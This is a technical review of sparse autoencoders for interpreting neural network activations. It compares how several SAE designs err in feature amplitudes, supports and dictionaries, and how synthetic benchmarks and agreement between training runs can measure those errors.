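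*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy network that compressed 32 known features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was zero 95% of the time, and the network learned to store the 22 most important and drop the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 atoms on the network's activations and compared an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE, each with about four active atoms.

| | Active atoms | Fall in reconstruction error | Mean change in amplitude |
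|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The L1 SAE's amplitudes were systematically too low. The TopK SAE had no such bias, but its error still fell by almost two-thirds, so many individual amplitudes must have been wrong, with errors that averaged out. For example, if two features both have strength 1 and an SAE returns 1.2 and 0.8, the mean is right but both amplitudes are wrong. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, says that TopK lets a model learn "precise feature strengths", but the test supports only the weaker claim that the strengths are right on average.

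The 64.8% also measures amplitude error only indirectly, because the refit minimises reconstruction error without using the true code. An input contains on average only 1.1 of the 22 stored features, since each is active 5% of the time, but the TopK code always had four active atoms. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from adjusting atoms whose features were absent.

The two percentages are relative to different starting errors, which averaged 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK over three training runs. If the same percentages applied to those averages, the refitted L1 SAE would have a lower error (about 0.0013) than the refitted TopK SAE (about 0.0037). However, the L1 dictionary contained a close match for only 77% of the stored features, while the TopK dictionary contained one for all of them.

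### Features that shrink without a penalty

Amplitudes can also be systematically low in an SAE with no sparsity penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed an SAE that has no biases, uses the transpose of its decoder matrix as its encoder, and has reconstruction error as its only loss. They proved that if the true feature directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the true dictionary $D$ minimises this loss. Even with that dictionary, the code is $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top Dh)$, which generally differs from the true amplitudes $h$.

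In their first example, one atom is perpendicular to two others, which point in opposite directions. The true code (0.5, 1, 0.8) becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the first feature appears to be the strongest instead of the second. A better encoder could not help, because the opposite features largely cancel in the activation itself. The code (0.5, 0.2, 0) produces exactly the same activation and is sparser than the true one.

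Their second example uses three atoms 120° apart. The one-step encoder turns the true code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) into (0.3, 0, 0), losing two features. Only part of this loss is unavoidable. Because the atoms sum to zero, the 0.3 shared by all three coefficients contributes nothing to the activation and can't be recovered from it. The remaining code, (0.4, 0.2, 0), reproduces the activation exactly, and per-sample inference could find it. The one-step encoder misses the second feature of that code and underestimates the first.

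Cui and colleagues also gave a condition for full recovery. If no two atoms have a positive inner product, and the probability that any given feature is active tends to zero, the true dictionary is optimal and the code is correct. If the SAE has as many atoms as there are features, the true dictionary is the only optimum, up to reordering. The result holds because almost every non-empty input contains a single feature when features are this rare. The input's inner product with that feature's atom gives the correct strength, and its inner products with all the other atoms are zero or negative.

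This condition is very restrictive. If features activate independently, an input can have at most 0.1 active features on average for about 95% of the inputs with any active features to have exactly one. SAEs for language models usually have tens of active atoms per token. The geometric requirement is also hard to meet, because $m$ dimensions can hold at most $2m$ directions with no positive inner products between them. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could therefore hold no more than 8,192 such features.

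Their proposed remedy starts from the difference between two errors. Let $e=h-\hat h$ be the error in the code. The SAE minimises the average of $\|De\|_2^2$, while correct recovery requires a small $\|e\|_2^2$, and

$$\|De\|_2^2-\|e\|_2^2=e^\top(D^\top D-I)\,e .$$

When atoms overlap, this difference can be negative, so a poor code can have a small reconstruction error. The reweighted SAE multiplies each dimension of the reconstruction error by a weight $\gamma_i$. This replaces $D^\top D$ in the formula with $D^\top\Gamma^2D$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. Dimensions in which many features overlap get smaller weights. The overlaps are unknown in practice, so Cui and colleagues set the weights from the variance of the activations, assuming that a dimension with high variance mixes fewer features.

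On synthetic data, reweighting brought the code closer to the true code when many features were active at once. On Pythia-160M, it raised the atoms' interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict, from a short description of an atom, which texts activate it. Higher scores suggest that the atoms correspond to clearer concepts, but they give little information about amplitudes. No choice of weights can recover features that cancel each other out in the activation, as in the first example.

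### The wrong number of active atoms

Removing shrinkage does not ensure the right support, and a TopK SAE can make support errors even if it ranks the atoms perfectly. Suppose that half of the inputs contain 20 features each, the other half contain 80, and $k$ is set to the average, 50. The SAE selects 30 false atoms for each input in the first half and misses 30 real ones for each input in the second. Precision and recall over all inputs are both 70%. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that using exactly $k$ atoms for every token is probably not ideal.

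BatchTopK avoids this problem if active atoms have higher readings than inactive ones throughout the batch. But it applies one threshold to every atom, so it can exclude a naturally weak feature while including interference on an atom with generally high readings. JumpReLU can set a different threshold for each atom.

Changing $k$ after training is not a reliable solution. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of a TopK SAE kept falling when they allowed slightly more active atoms than in training, but became much worse as they allowed more. Training never uses the readings outside the top $k$, so it doesn't make them suitable as amplitudes. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with $4k$ active atoms and given one-eighth of the weight, largely solved the problem but slightly reduced accuracy at the original $k$.

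A wrong $k$ can also damage the dictionary. Suppose that two perpendicular features, each of strength 1, are both present, but the SAE can use only one atom. An atom aligned with either feature leaves a squared error of 1, while an atom halfway between them reconstructs the activation perfectly, with an amplitude of $\sqrt2$. If the features often occur together, the SAE can learn this mixed atom, which matches neither feature.

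*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that this happens in trained SAEs. The synthetic data had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Some features tended to occur together and others tended to exclude each other, and 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 11 active atoms learned the true directions. With 18 it still learned many of them, but with 5 every atom was a mixture of features. Each atom gained a positive component of features that tended to occur with its own feature, and a negative component of features that tended to be absent when its own was present.

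These mixtures lower the loss. With five active atoms, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the number of active atoms is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Raising the number to 11 later in training did not fully repair the dictionary, but starting with too high a number and then lowering it did.

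In Bal's toy network, the TopK SAE reconstructed activations better as $k$ rose, but it recovered fewer of the stored features.

| $k$ | Reconstruction error | Stored features with a matching atom |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

In this network, even $k=4$ was well above the average of 1.1 stored features present. The dictionary was correct, but the code had about three more active atoms than there were features, so a correct dictionary does not imply a correct support.

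In real language models, the right number of active atoms is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and found that classifiers using a few atoms worked best when about 200 atoms were active in the SAE. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active atoms, which they take as evidence that most public SAEs are too sparse. This assumes that the best number for classification is also the one that recovers the true features.

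JumpReLU was less sensitive to this choice. In the synthetic experiment, its average number of active atoms stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalties. On Gemma-2-2b, it did much better at classification than BatchTopK when many atoms were active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each atom, while one global setting can be too high for some atoms and too low for others.

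### Opposite signs

The coefficients are non-negative in all of these designs, so if a network represents "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as opposite directions, the SAE needs two atoms, $d$ and $-d$, to cover them. If it learns only one, it misses the cases that need the other, however accurate its amplitudes are for the rest.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, let one atom represent both directions. Let $t_i=d_i^\top(y-b)$ be the projection onto the atom, and let $\pi_i=\alpha_it_i+\beta_i$ be the gate's reading, with a learned scale and bias. The code is

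$$\hat h_i=\begin{cases}\max(g_i^+t_i+c_i,\,0)&\pi_i>\delta_i^+\\[2pt]-\max(-g_i^-t_i+c_i,\,0)&\pi_i<-\delta_i^-\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The thresholds $\delta_i^+$ and $\delta_i^-$ determine the support, and the positive scales $g_i^+$ and $g_i^-$ and the bias $c_i$ determine the amplitude. Training follows that of the gated SAE. The sparsity penalty applies only to the part of the gate's reading beyond either threshold, and an auxiliary reconstruction keeps the gate informative.

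Wieciech and colleagues compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 atoms to a gated SAE with 32,768, on three kinds of activation in each of two language models. At an average of 64 active atoms, the smaller SAE's explained variance ranged from 0.8 percentage points below the larger one's to 2.2 points above it. The smaller SAE's share of dead atoms was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

These savings do not show that the underlying features have two signs. In the sign-aware SAEs, between 4% and 77% of the atoms were active often enough in both directions to calibrate each side. But when the researchers examined such atoms without knowing which SAE they came from, they rarely found an opposition between the two sides that they could name. Many atoms may therefore combine two unrelated features whose directions happen to be roughly opposite, with the sign of the coefficient indicating which feature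 is present.

Allowing negative coefficients can also make the support harder to identify. In the earlier example of three atoms 120° apart, a sign-aware SAE could replace the true code (1, 1, 0) with (0, 0, −1), which uses only one atom. It would then select only the feature that is absent.

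## Do the errors come from the encoder or from the dictionary?

An SAE may return the wrong code because its encoder computes the wrong coefficients even though the right atoms are available, or because its dictionary's atoms point in the wrong directions, so that no coefficients give the true features. To tell these apart, researchers keep a trained SAE's dictionary and replace its encoder with per-sample inference, usually FISTA, which solves the lasso separately for each activation. The resulting gain in accuracy measures the amortisation gap, the loss from using one fixed encoder for every input. Results from these experiments seem to conflict, and one paper exists in two versions with opposite conclusions, but differences in dictionary quality explain most of the conflict.

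### A limit on one-step encoders

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU cannot recover every sparse code. This holds even if the dictionary satisfies the RIP, which makes the sparse codes unique and recoverable by per-sample inference.

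The proof needs only codes with one or two active features. Leave out the biases and write the encoder as $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wy)$. Since $y=Dh$, the pre-activations are $Ah$ with $A=WD$, a square matrix with $N$ rows and columns. Now suppose that the encoder always returns the correct code. If only feature $i$ is active, its pre-activation is $A_{ii}h_i$, which must equal $h_i$, so $A_{ii}=1$. If feature $j$ is active as well, the pre-activation of $i$ becomes

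$$h_i+A_{ij}h_j .$$

It still has to equal $h_i$, so $A_{ij}=0$. The same argument applies to every pair, so $A$ is the identity matrix, which has rank $N$. But $A$ is a product that passes through only $m$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $m$. This is a contradiction because $m<N$.

Biases do not help, and neither do the thresholds and ranking rules from the previous section. In all these designs, the strength of an active atom is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, and the step with two features relies only on that property.

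That step concerns amplitudes, and an encoder can get them wrong even when it gets every support right. In the earlier example of three atoms 120° apart, the one-step readout gave a feature its correct strength when it was active alone, but half that strength when a second, equally strong feature was also active, so no single rescaling corrects both cases.

The theorem requires exact recovery of every sparse code, which is a strict standard. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier results in which a ReLU encoder close to the true dictionary finds the support of most randomly drawn codes. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers or iterations, and it gives no lower bound on the error, so the nonzero amortisation gap could be tiny.

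### Known and unknown dictionaries

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They first trained encoders directly on the true codes, which removes the dictionary from the problem. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units had an MCC about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder's. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, the difference was slightly larger.

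Next they supplied the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the activations. The encoders with a hidden layer did nearly 10% better than the one-step encoder, and per-sample optimisation starting from the SAE's code did best.

The ranking changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Per-sample optimisation on the SAE's own dictionary had about the same MCC as the SAE. Sparse coding, which also uses per-sample inference during training, scored over 10% higher than either, and its dictionary was about 10% better than the SAE's. So even in these small experiments, better inference helped much less on a learned dictionary than on the true one, unless it had also been used to learn that dictionary. But the training set had only 1,024 samples, and a better lasso solver improved sparse coding further, so the exact differences mean little.

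The absolute scores also need careful interpretation. The true strengths came from a standard normal distribution, which gives negative values half of the time. If the data kept those signs, a code that matched every positive strength exactly and was zero otherwise would have an MCC of only about 0.73.

Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might find features that the network cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues compared the interpretability of several encoding methods on the language model GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of score as Cui and colleagues. The median F1 score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both a one-step SAE and sparse coding. A more powerful encoder therefore doesn't necessarily produce less interpretable atoms, but this test doesn't measure whether GPT-2 uses them.

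### New combinations of known features

A fixed encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, so it may fail on others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their synthetic data to test this. Each input has at most $k$ active features with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random Gaussian matrix maps them to the activation. When feature 1 is active, the other active features come from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. Inputs without feature 1 can contain any combination of the other features, so every feature appears in training and only the combinations with feature 1 are new at test time.

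A version with three features in two dimensions shows how a more powerful encoder can fail on new combinations of features. The training data contained features 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. With an extra hidden layer of 256 units, the encoder recovered the training combinations almost perfectly. When features 1 and 3 were active together, it assigned every activation to one of the supports from the training data. FISTA has no training set to overfit, since it uses only the activation and the dictionary.

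With the true dictionary, FISTA had an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations as the number of features grew from 50 to 10,000, and at least 0.83 on withheld ones. The information needed to recover the code was therefore present in the activations. In a separate sweep over the number of dimensions, with 50 to 200 features, FISTA's score rose sharply to nearly 1 once $m$ passed roughly

$$2k\ln\frac Nk .$$

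The SAEs' scores levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even with enough dimensions for FISTA to succeed. Those scores are for familiar combinations, so the withheld combinations cannot be the main reason the SAEs did badly.

FISTA can have a high MCC without finding the exact support. For 10 active features out of 100, the formula above gives 46 dimensions, whereas Wainwright's threshold for the lasso to find the exact support is about 101. Between 46 and 101 dimensions, we should expect good correlations but also some small spurious coefficients.

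Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned dictionaries without an encoder, using a method they call DL-FISTA, which alternates FISTA with updates to the dictionary. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. As the number of training samples grew to 100,000, ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at around 0.35 to 0.45, and a JumpReLU SAE fell below 0.1. But DL-FISTA did worse with larger dictionaries, reaching an MCC of only about 0.3 at 10,000 features.

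### Swapping the encoder

To test whether the errors came from the encoder or the dictionary, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze each SAE's trained dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. This made little difference for most SAEs. Their MCC was between 0.15 and 0.4 with either the encoder or FISTA, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for DL-FISTA. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of from zero gave the same result after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem.

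The choice of penalty explains some of this but not most of it. The main experiments used $\lambda=0.1$, but at 5,000 features the best value was around 0.5. With that value, FISTA raised the MCC for ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries to 0.4, from roughly 0.25 with the SAE's encoder, but the true dictionary gave 0.95.

The atoms pointed in the wrong directions. At 5,000 features, their average cosine with the true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35. Their lengths were about right, and correcting the lengths did not improve the codes.

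The TopK SAE with 100 features was an exception. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true atoms, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 even on withheld combinations. In the experiment on training-set size, a TopK SAE's own encoder scored no more than about 0.45 on familiar combinations. These numbers come from different experiments, but they suggest that the dictionary was good and the errors came mostly from the encoder.

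Barin-Pacela and colleagues also measured the support directly, after matching each learned atom to a true one. Ten features were active in each input. The last column is the number of active atoms times the precision.

| SAE | Features | Active atoms | Precision | Correct atoms per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | 100 | about 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| TopK | 100 | 10 | 0.49 | 5 |
| ReLU | 5,000 | about 120 | 0.009 | 1 |
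| JumpReLU | 5,000 | about 300 | 0.005 | 1.5 |
| TopK | 5,000 | about 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders had a precision of 0.1, the same as if they had activated every atom, so they were hardly selecting. With 5,000 features, refitting the amplitudes on the SAE's support lowered the MCC, which can happen when the support is wrong.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat support precision as a measure of the encoder alone, but it isolates the encoder only if the dictionary is good. When a learned atom has a cosine of 0.3 with the feature it matches, the encoder may be right to leave it inactive when that feature is present. The low precision at 5,000 features could therefore come entirely from the dictionary. The TopK result at 100 features is more informative about the encoder, because the atoms were nearly right and half of the encoder's selections were still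 wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about TopK at larger sizes. The authors write that its advantage vanishes, but one figure caption gives its average cosine as above 0.9 at every size.

### Two versions of one conclusion

In their August 2026 abstract in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the errors to the encoder. They write that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that per-sample inference substantially improves performance on new combinations, even with a dictionary learned by an SAE. In their current preprint, they instead identify dictionary learning as the limiting factor and report that FISTA on an SAE's dictionary does not close the gap.

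The preprint is described as a slightly updated version of the published manuscript, so its text is the later one. But its list of corrections covers only the presentation of one table, on language models, and states that the original conclusions still hold. Either the proceedings page shows an abstract from an earlier draft, or the revision included changes that the list omits.

The preprint's appendix still contains parts of the older explanation. One passage calls the encoder the bottleneck, and another reports that FISTA on SAE dictionaries consistently beats the SAE encoder, especially on new combinations. The two versions therefore agree more on the facts than their abstracts suggest. The proceedings abstract emphasises the gain from replacing the encoder with FISTA, while the preprint emphasises the error that remains. For the SAEs in these experiments, the remaining error was usually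 much larger than the gain, so the preprint's conclusion is the better summary.

### How much a better encoder helps

If the benefit of per-sample inference depends on the dictionary, replacing the encoder with it should help a lot when the atoms are accurate and very little when they are not. Choi and colleagues provide data to check this. They generated 768-dimensional activations from between 3,072 and 12,288 features, with about 60 active per input. They trained SAEs on a million samples, then ran FISTA on the frozen dictionaries. In the table, cosine is the average similarity between learned and true atoms, and the last column is the fraction of the gap between the SAE's MCC and a perfect score of 1 that FISTA closed.

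| SAE | Features | Cosine | MCC, encoder | MCC, FISTA | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 85% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 62% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 15% |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0% |
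| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0% |

Most of the error came from the encoder when the dictionary was nearly perfect, but almost none of it did when the dictionary was poor. The pattern was the same when some features were much more common than others. The cosine of 0.181 in the last row is barely better than chance, since two unrelated random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.14.

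This explains both sets of earlier results. O'Neill and colleagues saw the clearest benefit from per-sample inference when they supplied the true dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested mostly poor dictionaries, and FISTA did well on the one good dictionary, which came from the TopK SAE with 100 features.

The TopK SAE with 3,072 features improved even though it used 60 atoms per input both before and after the swap. Undoing a uniform shrinkage could not have raised the MCC, so FISTA must have chosen better atoms, corrected strengths that were wrong by different amounts on different inputs, or both. The published scores do not separate these possibilities.

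### Learning the dictionary without an encoder

Swapping the encoder leaves the dictionary unchanged, but the original encoder helped to produce that dictionary. During training, each update to an atom depends on the coefficients that the encoder assigns to it. If the encoder activates an atom on the wrong inputs, the update pulls the atom towards whatever those inputs contain. Encoder errors during training can therefore cause errors in the dictionary, which swapping the encoder later won't fix.

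Choi and colleagues proposed this as a reason why SAEs learn unreliable dictionaries, and designed Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL) to avoid it. ConSDL has no encoder. For each batch of activations, it runs FISTA with the current dictionary and non-negative coefficients and refits the amplitudes. It then holds the codes fixed and takes a gradient step on the dictionary to reduce

$$\tfrac12\|y-D\hat h^{\text{refit}}-b\|_2^2+\gamma L_{\text{sim}} ,$$

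and finally rescales every atom to unit length. The term $L_{\text{sim}}$ penalises pairs of atoms that are active on the same input and whose cosine exceeds a set margin, which discourages the dictionary from learning the same direction twice.

On the synthetic data, ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which combined four dictionary sizes with four degrees of imbalance in how often features occur. In one of these settings, with 12,288 equally common features, the ReLU and TopK SAEs in the table above failed. ConSDL's success there shows that the activations contained enough information to learn the dictionary, so the SAEs failed because of their training.

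Per-sample inference alone doesn't explain ConSDL's results, because DL-FISTA also has no encoder and it failed on large dictionaries. ConSDL adds the refit and the similarity penalty, and it also had far more data. In the scaling experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the training set had 5,000 samples with ten active features each, so with 5,000 features, each one occurred only ten times on average. With 100 features and 100 samples, which gives the same average, DL-FISTA's MCC was about 0.5, and it needed ten times as many samples to reach 0.98. In the data that Choi and colleagues used, even the largest dictionary had almost 5,000 occurrences per feature when all features were equally common. A shortage of data may therefore partly explain DL-FISTA's failure on large dictionaries. Choi and colleagues could not get stable results from DL-FISTA in their own settings, so there is no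 direct comparison of the two methods.

Their synthetic data also favoured any method based on the lasso. The atoms were random, the features occurred independently, and there was no noise. The strengths clustered around 1, with only about 0.3% below 0.5, so hardly any features were near the threshold, where selection is hardest. Real activations are unlikely to meet these conditions.

ConSDL is also slower than a ReLU SAE. With 12,288 atoms on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, each training step took about 11 times as long per token, and computing a code took about 59 times as long.

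### Wrong atoms or wrong strengths

The measurements in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) make it possible to roughly divide the encoder's error between support and amplitude. An Expander SAE is a TopK SAE that saves memory by giving each atom only a few nonzero entries, in positions chosen at random before training. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder. The most compressed version for a layer of Pythia-70M had 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with seven nonzero entries per atom and 64 active atoms per input.

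Mendoza-Smith compared three ways of computing the code with the same dictionary. The error is the length of the unexplained part of the activation divided by the activation's length.

| Method | How it chooses 64 atoms | Amplitudes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | Largest pre-activations | Pre-activations | 0.570 |
| One-shot selection | Largest projections | Least squares | 0.546 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | One at a time | Least squares | 0.458 |

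The atoms chosen by the encoder and by one-shot selection overlapped by about 82%. Mendoza-Smith attributes the difference of 0.024 between the two methods to the least-squares refit. But some of the atoms also differed, because the encoder adds a learned bias before ranking them, so the 0.024 only approximates the amplitude error. It corresponds to a fall of about 8% in squared error, far less than the 65% that Bal found when refitting a TopK SAE on a toy network.

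One-shot selection and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) both use least-squares amplitudes on 64 atoms, so the remaining difference of 0.088 must come from the choice of atoms. By this measure, that choice accounts for about four-fifths of the encoder's extra error relative to OMP. One-shot selection ranks all the atoms by their overlap with the original activation, so it can choose several similar atoms that explain the same part of the activation. OMP avoids this. OMP can also add several atoms per step, with an error of 0.465 when adding four and 0.489 when adding 16.

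The better support in this comparison is better only in the sense that it gives a more accurate reconstruction. Nobody knows the true features of Pythia-70M, and the four-fifths figure may not hold for distance to the true code, since matching pursuit recovered features poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark.

The study also provides an indirect check on the theorem, which applies only when there are more atoms than dimensions. Mendoza-Smith measured how much of a language model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale from 0 (no better than setting the activation to zero) to 1 (no loss). On Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, switching from the encoder to OMP raised the score from 0.608 to 0.726 for the most compressed Expander SAE, which has 16,384 atoms, but only from 0.767 to 0.772 for an ordinary SAE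 with 240 atoms. With fewer atoms than dimensions, a linear encoder can in principle recover the code exactly, so OMP should improve on it very little.

Part of the Expander SAE's larger gain may come from tying the encoder to the decoder, which an ordinary SAE does not do. But replacing the encoder with OMP also substantially reduced the error of an ordinary SAE with 4,096 atoms on Pythia-70M, from 0.365 to 0.279.

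### Dead, duplicate and split atoms

Comparing codes does not reveal some dictionary faults. An atom can be dead, or two atoms can be near-duplicates. A feature can split across several atoms, or a specific feature can absorb a general one, so that the atom for "animal" stays inactive whenever the atom for "dog" is active. According to Choi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2026) connect amortised inference to absorption, splitting and dead atoms. If that connection is causal, removing the encoder should reduce all three.

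Removing the encoder was not enough to prevent dead atoms. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries with 12,288 atoms on activations from Pythia-160M. They used per-sample inference in every version and added the other parts of ConSDL separately. They adjusted the penalty so that each version had between 108 and 133 active atoms per input.

| Version | Dead atoms | Duplicate atoms | Variance explained |
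|---|---|---|---|
| FISTA only | 9,767 | 2,144 | 69% |
| FISTA and refit | 0 | 3,191 | 92% |
| FISTA and similarity penalty | 8,652 | 239 | 72% |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 93% |

FISTA alone left about four-fifths of the dictionary dead, whereas TopK SAEs on the same model had almost no dead or duplicate atoms. The refit fixed this by improving the dictionary, since it cannot itself activate an atom. Without the refit, the shrunken amplitudes distort each update, and the method needed a penalty twice as large to reach a similar sparsity. An atom that FISTA never selects can then stay dead, as in a TopK SAE. Amplitude errors during training can therefore worsen the dictionary and, as a result, the supports.

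FISTA alone does not always produce dead atoms. On CLIP, a vision model, it produced none, but it produced 9,270 duplicates. The refit reduced these to 5,564, and adding the similarity penalty left one.

Splitting is harder to judge. Choi and colleagues compared dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 atoms on four models, using only atoms that reappeared in repeated training runs. With ConSDL, 45% to 55% of the atoms in the smaller dictionary had at least two close counterparts in the larger one, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU SAEs. On CLIP, one atom for golden retrievers corresponded to six atoms for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Choi and colleagues interpret these as finer concepts, but they could equally be one feature split into six. We cannot tell which from the similarity between atoms unless we know which features CLIP uses.

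## How can the two errors be measured when the true features are unknown?

When nobody knows the true code, researchers can test a method on synthetic data, train it several times and compare the results, or check how well the code reconstructs the activation. These checks can expose a bad decomposition, but they can't confirm that a decomposition of real activations has the right support.

### Synthetic benchmarks

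Synthetic data come with the true dictionary and codes, so a benchmark can score supports and amplitudes separately. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called BeFOND on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark of 16,384 features. For each activation, BeFOND repeatedly updates the probability that each feature is present, without using an encoder. A feature that already explains part of the activation makes overlapping features less probable.

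They reported three scores: the F1 averaged over all features, the F1 averaged over the least frequent quarter of features, and the average cosine between learned and true atoms. They call the last one MCC, but it compares directions, while the MCC used so far compares coefficients. With one atom available per true feature, BeFOND beat every tested SAE on all three scores.

Rare features need a separate score because they hardly affect a total. Suppose that the $i$-th most common of 16,384 features is active with a frequency proportional to $1/i$. The rarest quarter of the features then accounts for under 3% of all activations, so a method that missed all of those activations could still have a recall of 97% over the whole data set. Its average F1 over features would be at most 0.75, and its F1 on the rarest quarter would be zero.

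Rare features are also harder to learn. Training averages an atom's updates over many inputs, so the average update shrinks in proportion to the feature's frequency. With the frequencies above, Vafaii and colleagues' analysis implies that plain gradient descent corrects the slowest part of the dictionary at least 16,384 times more slowly than the fastest. BeFOND rescales the updates to compensate. Their proof that this equalises the learning rates assumes that the codes are fixed and that the model's expected feature frequencies match the inferred ones.

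None of the three scores measures amplitudes. F1 does not use them, and the cosine does not use the codes at all. BeFOND also models each feature as on or off, so a value of 0.5 expresses uncertainty about whether the feature is present, not half amplitude. A benchmark that stores the true codes could add the amplitude bias on correctly detected features as a fourth score.

The larger limitation is that researchers have to choose how to generate the data. Choi and colleagues' SAEs succeeded in some synthetic settings and failed in others, and they point out that nobody knows which setting is closest to real activations. Every synthetic benchmark also builds its activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, so it cannot test whether real activations have that structure.

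### Agreement between training runs

With real activations, researchers can instead train the same SAE several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compare the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an SAE with 131,000 atoms on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

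More recent results show better agreement between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched the atoms of two runs one to one and reported an average cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This does not contradict the 30%, which counts recurring features rather than averaging cosines.

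Disagreement between runs is evidence of error if the dictionary has exactly one atom per feature. If two runs' atoms for the same feature have a cosine of 0.7, they are about 46° apart, so at least one must be about 23° or more from the true direction. This inference fails when the dictionary has more atoms than there are features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data with 80 features. The average cosine with the true atoms was 0.95, but between runs it was only 0.77. They explain that several atoms can match one feature about equally well, so different runs can produce different ones. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, because the first average covers the best 80 pairs and the second covers all 160 atoms.

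Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Choi and colleagues compared agreement with true recovery across methods and synthetic settings, and found correlations of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients. The correlations are high partly because the settings range from almost complete failure to almost perfect recovery. Over that range, even a rough indicator correlates well with the truth, so the correlations are little evidence that agreement can rank two fairly good methods. Choi and colleagues also warn that agreement does not establish recovery.

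On activations from four real models, ConSDL's dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.84 between runs, and its coefficients had an average MCC of 0.78. These scores were 18% and 36% higher than the average SAE's, and 2% and 13% higher than those of the best competitor on each measure.

A flaw that every run shares can raise the agreement between runs. On CLIP, the FISTA-only version of ConSDL had thousands of duplicate atoms, yet its runs agreed more closely than those of the full method, with an average cosine of 0.84 against 0.78. On Pythia-160M, the version with FISTA and a refit also had duplicate atoms and higher agreement than the full method. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates before comparing runs, that version's agreement fell, while the full method's stayed high.

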